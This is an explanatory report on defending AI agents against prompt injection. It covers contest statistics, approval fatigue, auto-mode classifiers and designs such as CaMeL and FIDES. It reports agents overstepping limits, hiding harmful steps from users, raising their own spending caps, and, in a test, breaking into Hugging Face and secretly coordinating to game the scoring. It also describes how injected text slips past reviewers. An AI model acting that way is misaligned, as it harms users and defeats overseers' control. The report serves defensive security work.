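Leaks are slightly higher in the last column, but that column includes direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. When the hostile text came from a third party, such as a stranger emailing Email-Bot, prohibited actions succeeded 36.8% of the time and leaks 29.8%. A year earlier, Zhan and colleagues had found the opposite in tests on GPT-4, where data stealing succeeded about twice as often as direct harm. Their attacks were fixed texts, whereas the contestants could revise theirs until an ordinary-looking request worked. That may explain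 the reversal, though the models and tasks also differed.

A gap of seven points is weak evidence of a real difference. The organizers didn't match the leak scenarios with the action scenarios for difficulty, so a few easy tasks in one category could have produced it. The rates are successes per user session, and a session presumably often included several attempts. That would explain why the rates are so much higher than the 3.4% we get by dividing the 62,000 or so successes by 1.8 million attempts. The gap hardly matters for a patient attacker, because contestants eventually made every model fail in every scenario.

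Many of the same organizers ran another contest for the 2026 paper by Dziemian and colleagues. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, all of them indirect injections, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The success rate was 4.82% against agents that used tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents.

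Dziemian and colleagues didn't publish separate rates for leaks and actions, and we can't infer them from the scoring. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a software check confirmed that the agent had taken a specific harmful step. Some of those steps leaked data, such as attaching a financial statement to a calendar invitation. Others changed something, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

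The contest did measure concealment, which matters more for actions than for leaks. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also kept it out of its final answer, which is often all that a user reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful step in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5 concealed the harmful step only about 24% of the time, so it must have taken that step in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. An agent that reports what it did reduces the harm, because a user who learns about a deleted appointment straight away can usually restore it. Reporting a leak immediately helps less, because the attacker already has the data.

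The success rates in both contests are higher than real attackers should expect. In the 2026 contest, contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which step they had to make the agent take, and the organizers asked vendors to turn off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. The organizers chose every goal in both contests, so we can't infer from the results which harm a criminal would have pursued.

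### Comparing frequency with severity

We can now put rough numbers into the formula. Writing A for unauthorized actions and L for leaks, the ratio of the two harms is

harm(A) / harm(L) = (attempts A / attempts L) × (success rate A / success rate L) × (average loss A / average loss L).

The 2025 contest gives about 1.2 for the middle term (36.8 divided by 29.8). OpenAI's "most often" could mean that leaks make up 51% of attempts or 95%. If all the remaining attempts aim at unauthorized actions, there are between about 1 and 19 leak attempts for each action attempt. For the two harms to be equal, the average loss from an action would then have to be between slightly less than the average loss from a leak and about 15 times as much. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the average losses, and nobody has those figures.

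Instead, we have researchers' judgements. Unit 42 rated both deleting databases and leaking sensitive information "critical", its top category, and put unauthorized transactions one level lower. Its scale therefore doesn't support a general claim that actions are worse. Losses from prompt injection also seem to have been modest for a long time. In a September 2025 *Economist* article that he quotes on his blog, Willison said that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". The compromise of Cline a few months later also did little damage. But a few very large losses can dominate an average, so a record of small losses is weak evidence about the worst case.

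Leaks are probably still the more common aim of attacks on assistants, and the evidence doesn't show that unauthorized actions have done more harm overall. For some agents, though, unauthorized action is clearly the larger risk. These agents can pay suppliers or deploy code without approval, and they hold little private data or have no easy way to send it out. For an assistant that reads a lawyer's correspondence and can only write drafts, a leak is the larger risk. Designers can usually tell which risk is larger for their own agent without waiting for better overall statistics.

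### Actions that no attacker asked for

Some of the most alarming unauthorized actions of 2026 did not involve prompt injection. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no outsider had planted instructions for them to follow. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been coordinating through an unapproved message board. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

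These were unauthorized actions, since OpenAI had not authorized its agents to attack a real company. But they don't show that injected actions have overtaken injected leaks, because they happened without an attacker. In the earlier notation, an unauthorized action through injection requires U ∧ E, while an action without an attacker requires only E. Leaks can happen without an attacker too, as at Meta, where an employee followed an agent's bad advice and exposed data to colleagues.

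Willison distinguishes accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database, from prompt injection, which worries him more. His priority makes sense when the mistakes are random, because an attacker can choose the most valuable target and send the same message to thousands of agents. It is less convincing in the Hugging Face case, where hundreds of agents persistently pursued the same target although nobody had instructed them to.

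After an incident, it can be difficult to tell whether hostile text caused the agent's action, because the agent might have done the same thing without it. In the payment study at Cornell Tech and Yale, more models raised their users' spending caps when the inbox was clean than when it held an attacker's email encouraging them to. An investigator who saw only the runs with the email would have blamed the email for every increase. A better test is to rerun the same task several times without the hostile text and compare how often the action occurs.

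The cause also determines which defences could have helped. Filtering out hostile instructions or training a model to distrust strangers' emails can't stop an agent that never received such instructions. Limits on what an agent can reach or change work regardless of why it acts, provided it can't get around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be under such limits.

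## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

Fixed limits can't handle every case. An agent that answers a company's mail has to write to outsiders, and a list of permitted tools can't separate the messages it should send from those it shouldn't. Meta's Rule of Two calls for supervision in such cases. In 2025, Meta preferred human approval to automated overseers, but in 2026 models do much of the approving in coding tools such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

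### What an approver has to see

An approval step pauses the agent before a tool call and asks someone to allow or refuse it. OpenAI advises companies to show the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The prompt "Allow Email-Bot to use your mail account?" doesn't tell the user what will be sent or to whom. A useful prompt would name the contract that Email-Bot is about to send and say that the address is outside the company. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, recommends also showing whether the action can be undone.

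Commands are harder to judge because their text may not show what they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 incident reports to problems with user review. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that clears out old build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command with the network disconnected. A second model then reads a short report of what changed and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. On 682 tasks, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. One of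 the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but it ran with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the comparison doesn't measure the product that Anthropic ships. Caper can test only local effects, because restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or payment.

A reviewer who sees an exact description of the next step may still miss the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can catch the violation only by knowing what went into the file.

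They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
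| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens differed by ten approvals out of 120, which could be chance. The volunteers were unpaid, and the analysis was exploratory. People using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the bare prompt, so someone who received 100 such requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them.

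The description should come from software that records the tool call, because an agent's own explanation can sway the person reading it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 analysts worked with Claude Code on a report. For each of four decisions, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The result doesn't show that people would accept a dangerous option, since both options were reasonable, but it does suggest that a supervisor who relies on the agent's account is not checking the action independently.

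### Why people click through

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

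Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session and about 5% of the time after answering 50 or more prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue. As users get used to approving harmless prompts, reading the next one carefully seems less worthwhile.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They had little to lose in a test environment, and their job was to write code. Hossain's volunteers only had to review requests, and they refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the barest prompt. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but people seem to do much better when they have only a few decisions to make and know that checking is their task.

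People also turn off permission prompts that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that pre-approves shell commands. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so vendors shouldn't treat it as evidence of trust.

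Having people set permission rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants were asked to approve or reject each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer.

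These participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved the actions when prompted. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Subtracting the two gaps puts people who approved each action about six points ahead of the automated reviewer, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The difference may be due to chance, but Yan's participants faced only 18 prompts, too few for much fatigue to build up.

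### How auto mode works

Auto mode is Anthropic's answer to the fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how a second model, called a classifier, takes over most approvals:

1. Software allows low-risk actions without a review, such as reading files or editing them inside the project.
2. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only if the quick check raises a concern.
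3. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools return. This keeps a hostile web page from addressing the classifier directly and the agent from justifying its actions to it. However, the classifier also lacks information about where details came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. A separate check scans tool results for injection attempts and warns the agent about them.

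Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while sessions without a user present still started in manual mode. GitHub Copilot's assisted mode is more cautious. It lets a model approve only actions that the model classes as clearly safe, and the rest wait for a person, Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*.

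### What the 89% means

Anthropic ran auto mode on the commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had rejected. Both allowed 110. Having a tester check whatever auto mode allowed would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943, so a tired person adds little protection to a model's review, at least for prompts like these.

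These commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode did worse when the danger depended on what the user had agreed to. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped a user's request, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting its history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, which wrote synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

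Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. An agent can also try again after a refusal. Anthropic instructs it not to work around a block, but participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had reason to wonder what "deny" means if an agent can find another way to do the same thing.

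### The Trajectory Labs test

The tester study measured dangerous commands in general. For prompt injection, Anthropic cites the Trajectory Labs test, which also covered OpenAI's Codex. The firm ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times on the versions of both products available on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud, in a real deployment.

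| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Codex's reviewer appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test can't show the same for auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode. The zero successes with auto mode are therefore mainly evidence of the models' own resistance.

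Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the results. The attacks were therefore new to every model in the table, but nobody had adapted them to those models or to auto mode. As with the browser tests of Opus 5, a test with no successful attacks in 72 scenarios can't rule out that attacks would succeed in a few percent of others.

The comparison between companies has further limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic chose and paid the testing firm, although it didn't see the scenarios beforehand.

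Given these limits, Willison's request for independent confirmation is reasonable, and so is his worry about harmful steps that look ordinary. Attackers can also mislead approvers. Rehberger and the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* both report attacks that got past automated reviewers in current coding tools. Willison responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

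### Enforced controls and advisory checks

OpenAI's guide for companies distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. An enforced control is a policy that software applies every time, such as refusing an unapproved destination or a payment above a threshold. An advisory check is a judgement, for example by a model that notices something ambiguous and recommends asking a person. OpenAI writes that advisory checks "should never be the only protection against effects that must not occur automatically".

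Auto mode doesn't fit neatly into either category, because software enforces the classifier's verdict but a model makes the judgement. The same is true of Anthropic's "hard denies", actions such as data exfiltration that the classifier should never approve, because the classifier must first recognise an action as one of these. By contrast, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code's deny rules block matching tools in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks.

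A deny rule can still fail if it blocks one way of causing an effect and leaves another open. Google's Antigravity agent, for example, used the command line to read a file that its other tools would not open. OpenAI therefore recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect. A rule against one delete command is weaker than a database account without permission to delete, because the database will reject any delete command the agent tries.

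Consistent with this, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of those changes. Given how the testers performed, it matters that the review is careful.

### Which actions suit which check

| Kind of action | Who or what should decide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice and undo, within the agent's own workspace | An automated reviewer | Editing code under version control, running tests |
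| Sometimes right, but costly or impossible to undo | A person, with the effect, resource and destination on screen | Deploying to a live system, sending a contract to a new recipient, paying a new supplier |
| Never right for this agent | Software that refuses | Sending out stored passwords, deleting backups, raising its own spending cap |

Automated review suits the actions in the first row because there are too many for a person to read, and a miss does little harm. It also leaves people fewer decisions, so they can spend more time on each. A designer should count how many requests each person gets in a day and, if the approval rate is near 100%, test whether anyone is reading them. One way is to plant a harmless but obviously wrong request now and then, as Anthropic's vendor did.

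Developers or administrators should set the blocks before users start. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they could have chosen "never", then approved actions that nobody had requested. A block also stops repeated attempts, which neither a person nor a classifier does reliably.

The hardest actions to assign to a reviewer are those an agent takes often and can't undo. A support agent that emails 500 customers a day would send too many messages for a person to review, and an automated reviewer that missed even 1% of the harmful ones would eventually let some through. The company can narrow the agent's permission until the harm from a missed message is tolerable, for instance by letting the agent reply only to the customer who wrote in, attach no files and send at most a set number of messages an hour. It could also hold each message for ten minutes so that someone who notices a problem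 can cancel it. If the agent can't do the job within such limits, it should draft the messages for staff to send.

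## Agent designs that keep untrusted text away from consequential actions

Approvals and fixed limits apply after a model has decided what to do. A designer can also arrange the agent's parts so that hostile text can't influence the decision. Nasr and colleagues did not include agents designed this way in their adaptive tests.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind these designs. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". Consequential actions include leaks and damaging changes. The principle doesn't depend on whether the agent holds secrets or how many risky properties it has. An agent may read strangers' mail and also make payments, as long as nothing in the mail can cause a harmful payment.

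The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Choose another permitted action, if the text is in the user's own request |
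| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model reads and has no tools, while another uses tools and never reads outside text | Return a false value |
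| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which calls tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the lookup that came first |

### Fixing the plan before reading

Suppose Email-Bot's user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. Before opening any messages, the model commits to two steps, fetching the unread mail and summarising it. Software then runs those steps and blocks any other tool call. Spam containing instructions to forward or delete the inbox can't trigger either action, because neither is in the plan.

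The plan fixes which tools run, but not their inputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who asks an assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan must include a mailbox search and a reply. Hidden text in the sender's email could make the assistant search for something more sensitive and leak it in the reply, encoded in invisible characters, without adding a step to the plan.

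Broad tools weaken the protection further. Even if a plan allows only a file-search command and a move command, hostile text could make the agent find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

An agent with a fixed plan also can't do jobs where it must read something to know what to do, such as working through a to-do list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 97 tasks in AgentDojo by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. The steps depend on it in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the tasks in banking and in the messaging app Slack.

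### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

In April 2023, Simon Willison proposed another division of labour in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He imagined an assistant called Marvin that could update a to-do list from an email. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

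The privileged model must not read the quarantined model's answer either, because the answer may contain the attacker's instructions. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name, such as "email summary 1". The privileged model can have the software display or send the item with that name, and the software fills in the contents only when it carries out the step. Alternatively, the software can show the privileged model an answer too restricted to hold instructions, such as a number or a yes or no.

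This design stops instructions in an email from triggering a deletion. But suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address when it looks for Bob's. The privileged model will then send the document there without having seen any of the attacker's text.

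### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this hole and designed CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted the criticism of his own pattern and explained the new system. For the request about Bob, CaMeL works roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the notes, extracts a document name and an address, fetches the document and sends it.
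2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. When a line needs something from the notes, the interpreter passes them to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Since the address came from the notes, it inherits their tag.
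4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. The policy for sending mail might allow only trusted recipients, so an unfamiliar address taken from the notes would make the software stop and ask the user.

These tags are a form of taint tracking. An injection can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but the answer is tagged, and software decides how tagged values may be used. The quarantined model's job is simple enough for a smaller model on the user's own machine. The company that supplies the privileged model would then never see the user's mail.

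The designers claim "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". An attacker can't add a step to the program, and a value from the attacker can't go anywhere the policy forbids. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the designers argued for this security from the system's structure but did not prove it. The guarantee also depends on the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. The designers admit that this is a burden and that frequent approval requests could cause fatigue. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

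*ToolFence* (2026) re-ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input.

CaMeL reduces task completion more when the work is less predictable. Its designers say that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, whose tools have clear names and return tidy data. Using a computer through its screen is much harder to plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the planning model never sees the screen and has to anticipate everything that might appear there, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Smaller open models improved by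 up to 19%, presumably because the structured plan helped them.

### FIDES: separate rules for acting and for disclosing

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data x with data y, software works out the labels of the result:

- The result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
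- readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), the people who may read both.

Suppose that a stranger's email has the readers {stranger, user} and a contract has the readers {user, lawyer}. A summary of both is untrusted, and only the user may read it. FIDES checks two policies against such labels before a tool call:

- Under the action policy, a consequential call goes ahead only if it rests on trusted data.
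- Under the disclosure policy, data goes out only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

These are Biba's integrity rules and Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules, applied to tool calls. The disclosure policy would stop the agent from sending the summary to the lawyer, but preventing a hijacked agent from deleting the contract requires the action policy.

If the planning model read the stranger's email directly, everything it wrote afterwards would be untrusted, and the action policy would block it from doing much. FIDES avoids this by hiding a tool's result in a named variable whenever reading it would lower the model's standing. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and put any meeting request in the calendar. The agent could take these steps:

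1. It fetches the emails into variables that it can't read.
2. It has a quarantined model check them for a meeting request and answer only yes or no.
3. It reads that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Strictly speaking, the third step exposes the planning model to untrusted data, since an attacker could have influenced the answer. But a yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can make an exception for it. (Costa and colleagues describe this restricted answer as part of the design but left it out of the version they tested.)

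In their tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against a plain agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provided the security, and the hidden variables mainly let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on. The table gives the share of tasks completed without attacks using o1, a stronger model.

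| Tasks | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Simple average | 84% | 44% | 61% |

The guarantee lowered task completion by about 23 percentage points. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only about six points, but that is for FIDES without its checks, when attacks can succeed. Better models recover some of the loss, since the weaker GPT-4o averaged only 50% with the checks on. They can't recover all of it, because some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. Many of the banking failures were of this kind, and refusing them was correct.

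The zero is more reassuring than most zeros from fixed sets of attacks, because it depends on software comparing labels, not on a model recognising an attack. A cleverer message would still be marked as untrusted. But labelling was easier in the benchmark, where Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the attacks used it. A company has to predict which fields an attacker could write to.

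For consequential tools such as bank transfers, the tested version of FIDES checked whether the decision to make the call was trusted but ignored the labels on the call's details. An agent whose trusted plan was to pay an invoice could therefore have taken the account number from a hostile email. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy that also requires the recipient to come from trusted data, and designers of agents that handle money should use it.

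### What the tracking misses

Labels track data as it moves, but an agent can also reveal information through its choice of actions. Suppose a program reads a confidential memo and sends Bob the word "hello" only if the memo mentions a merger. The word isn't secret, so the call passes the check, but Bob learns about the merger if he knows how the program works. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't prevent such indirect flows, since preventing them would rule out most useful behaviour. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes a test agent that leaks in this way even though all its calls pass the tag check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds a similar gap in CaMeL when a program skips a branch, though it regards a leak of one bit per run as unremarkable for systems of this type. An agent that runs thousands of times a day could leak more.

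Attackers can also steer an agent through the choices in its plan. In Foerster and colleagues' system, hostile text on the screen can't add a step, but it can determine which prepared branch the agent follows. The researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. Because the plan included dismissing cookie banners, the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL would normally check such an action against a policy, but a click may close a window or submit an order, depending on what is at that point on the screen. The researchers therefore left out the policies and tested cross-checks between different views of the page, though they expect these checks to be fallible.

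*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a design that hides more of the screen. Before the agent sees a page, software redraws the untrusted regions as labelled boxes. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a box, but the answer has to be a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. The paper also recommends writing rules that name the trusted parts of a page rather than the untrusted parts, because if someone forgets a rule, the agent sees too little, which is inconvenient but safe.

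Protecting each agent separately can still leave a gap when agents pass work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One reads a database that contains hostile text, and both it and the coordinating agent correctly treat that text as data. But the text then reaches an email agent in a message, which that agent's planning model treats as its user's request. The email agent follows the attacker's instruction and sends out private information. To prevent this, the tag marking text as untrusted has to stay attached when the text passes between agents.

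### Reading one site and acting on another

Google Chrome applies a looser version of the same principle to agents that work on the open web. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists that the browser keeps for each session. The agent may read sites on the read-only list, and may read, click and type on sites on the read-writable list.

If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable. A hostile comment under the recipe couldn't make the agent post on the recipe site or open the user's webmail, because the browser would block both actions. The browser would also hide from the agent any advertisement on the page that comes from a site in neither group. Data the agent has read can go only to sites where the agent may act, and a check similar to OpenAI's Safe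 Url allows addresses written by the model only if they are known public ones.

A separate gating function, which doesn't see web content, decides which sites belong on the lists. For a new site, it uses a version of the model that reviews the agent's actions. Ordinary software enforces the lists, but a model helps decide which sites are on them.

The boundary also can't separate trusted from untrusted text within one site. A shop's page may contain both a hostile customer review and the button that places an order. Chrome's design has the agent ask the user before it completes a purchase, sends a message or signs in with a saved password, so the final decision rests with a user who may be tired of being asked.

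The first version Google built was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. In August, Berschadski (2026) restated Chrome's approach in *Future Mode Part 2* and described limiting agents to sites relevant to their task, but did not mention a separate read-only list. Google may not have built the full separation yet.

### When the design has to be looser

Many agents can't follow a fixed plan because they have to find out what needs doing. A coding agent, for example, has to read an error message before it can choose a fix. Its designer can still make it harder for hostile text to cause serious damage.

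One design limits the agent's credentials to a single task. If a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's dental appointment, software can issue a credential that works only for that calendar entry and expires in ten minutes. A hostile invitation elsewhere in the calendar might still get the agent to pick the wrong time, but the agent couldn't delete other entries. The software has to issue the credential before the agent reads anything untrusted, or an attacker could influence what the credential covers.

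Costa and colleagues also tested a cruder version of this idea. Before the agent started, a model removed every tool that the task didn't seem to need. This cut successful attacks from 152 to 20 without labels or policies. The remaining attacks presumably used tools that the task did need. A narrow credential can help there, because it limits both which tools the agent has and which records they can access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly advise replacing general commands with narrow ones. For example, a tool that can only search would replace a standard file-search command, which can also run programs.

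An agent can also propose a change for someone else to carry out, as coding agents do when they open a pull request. This works well if the reviewer can see everything that matters. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a hijacked coding agent could get around the review. The agent adds a line of code that requires a malicious package, and the developer installs the package when the program fails to run. The agent thus avoids the approval it might need to install the package itself. A proposal can also contain hostile text, so another agent that reads it shouldn't treat it as trusted.

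An undo period either delays an action's effect, like the ten-minute hold on the support agent's messages, or keeps the old version for a while, for instance by moving deleted mail to a folder that the agent can't empty. Unlike most remedies that rely on reversal, a delay can prevent leaks, because the data hasn't been sent yet. It only helps if somebody checks the queue and the agent can't shorten the delay. Agents in the Cornell Tech and Yale study could change a similar limit by raising their own spending caps.

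The most dependable limits are in the system that the agent changes, such as a database account without permission to delete. They hold even if someone steals the agent's password. However, the database, like Tymshare's operating system, has little information about the reason for a request. It can restrict which records change and by how much, but the agent's design has to ensure that the change serves the task.

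### A purchasing agent under three sets of rules

Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up orders and prices in the purchasing database, pays invoices by bank transfer and answers suppliers' questions. In a typical week, it receives 200 messages. Of these, 150 are invoices that match an order exactly, 20 are invoices with a discrepancy, such as a wrong amount or new bank details, and 30 are questions about orders. These numbers are invented.

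Four attacks seem likely. A competitor poses as a supplier and tries to get another supplier's prices. A stranger sends an invoice for goods nobody ordered. A thief who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox asks for payment to a new account. A supplier bills twice for the same order.

A designer who followed the lethal trifecta would probably remove external communication by cutting off the agent's outgoing email and web access. The prices could still leak through a bank transfer, because it can carry a short message to the recipient. Hostile text could make the agent pay a cent to the competitor's account and write the prices in the reference field, so the designer would also have to set that field's wording in advance. The other three attacks would still work because they don't require secrets. Removing access to private data would be worse, since the agent would lose the order records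 that could expose a false invoice.

The agent has all three properties in Meta's rule. Without [A] it couldn't read suppliers' mail, and without [B] it couldn't reach the orders or the bank account. A one-way switch wouldn't help, since the agent has to pay after it has read the invoice. That leaves supervision, with a person approving every payment and reply. If staff took 33 seconds per decision, like Hossain's volunteers with the best screen, 200 approvals would take almost two hours a week. If they were also no more accurate than those volunteers, they would approve about a quarter of the attacks. The request to use a new account would be especially hard to recognize as an attack, because the supplier, the order and the amount would all be genuine.

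Under information-flow rules, the designer would rebuild the process around what each message is allowed to influence:

1. Staff approve a fixed program, and no message can add a step to it.
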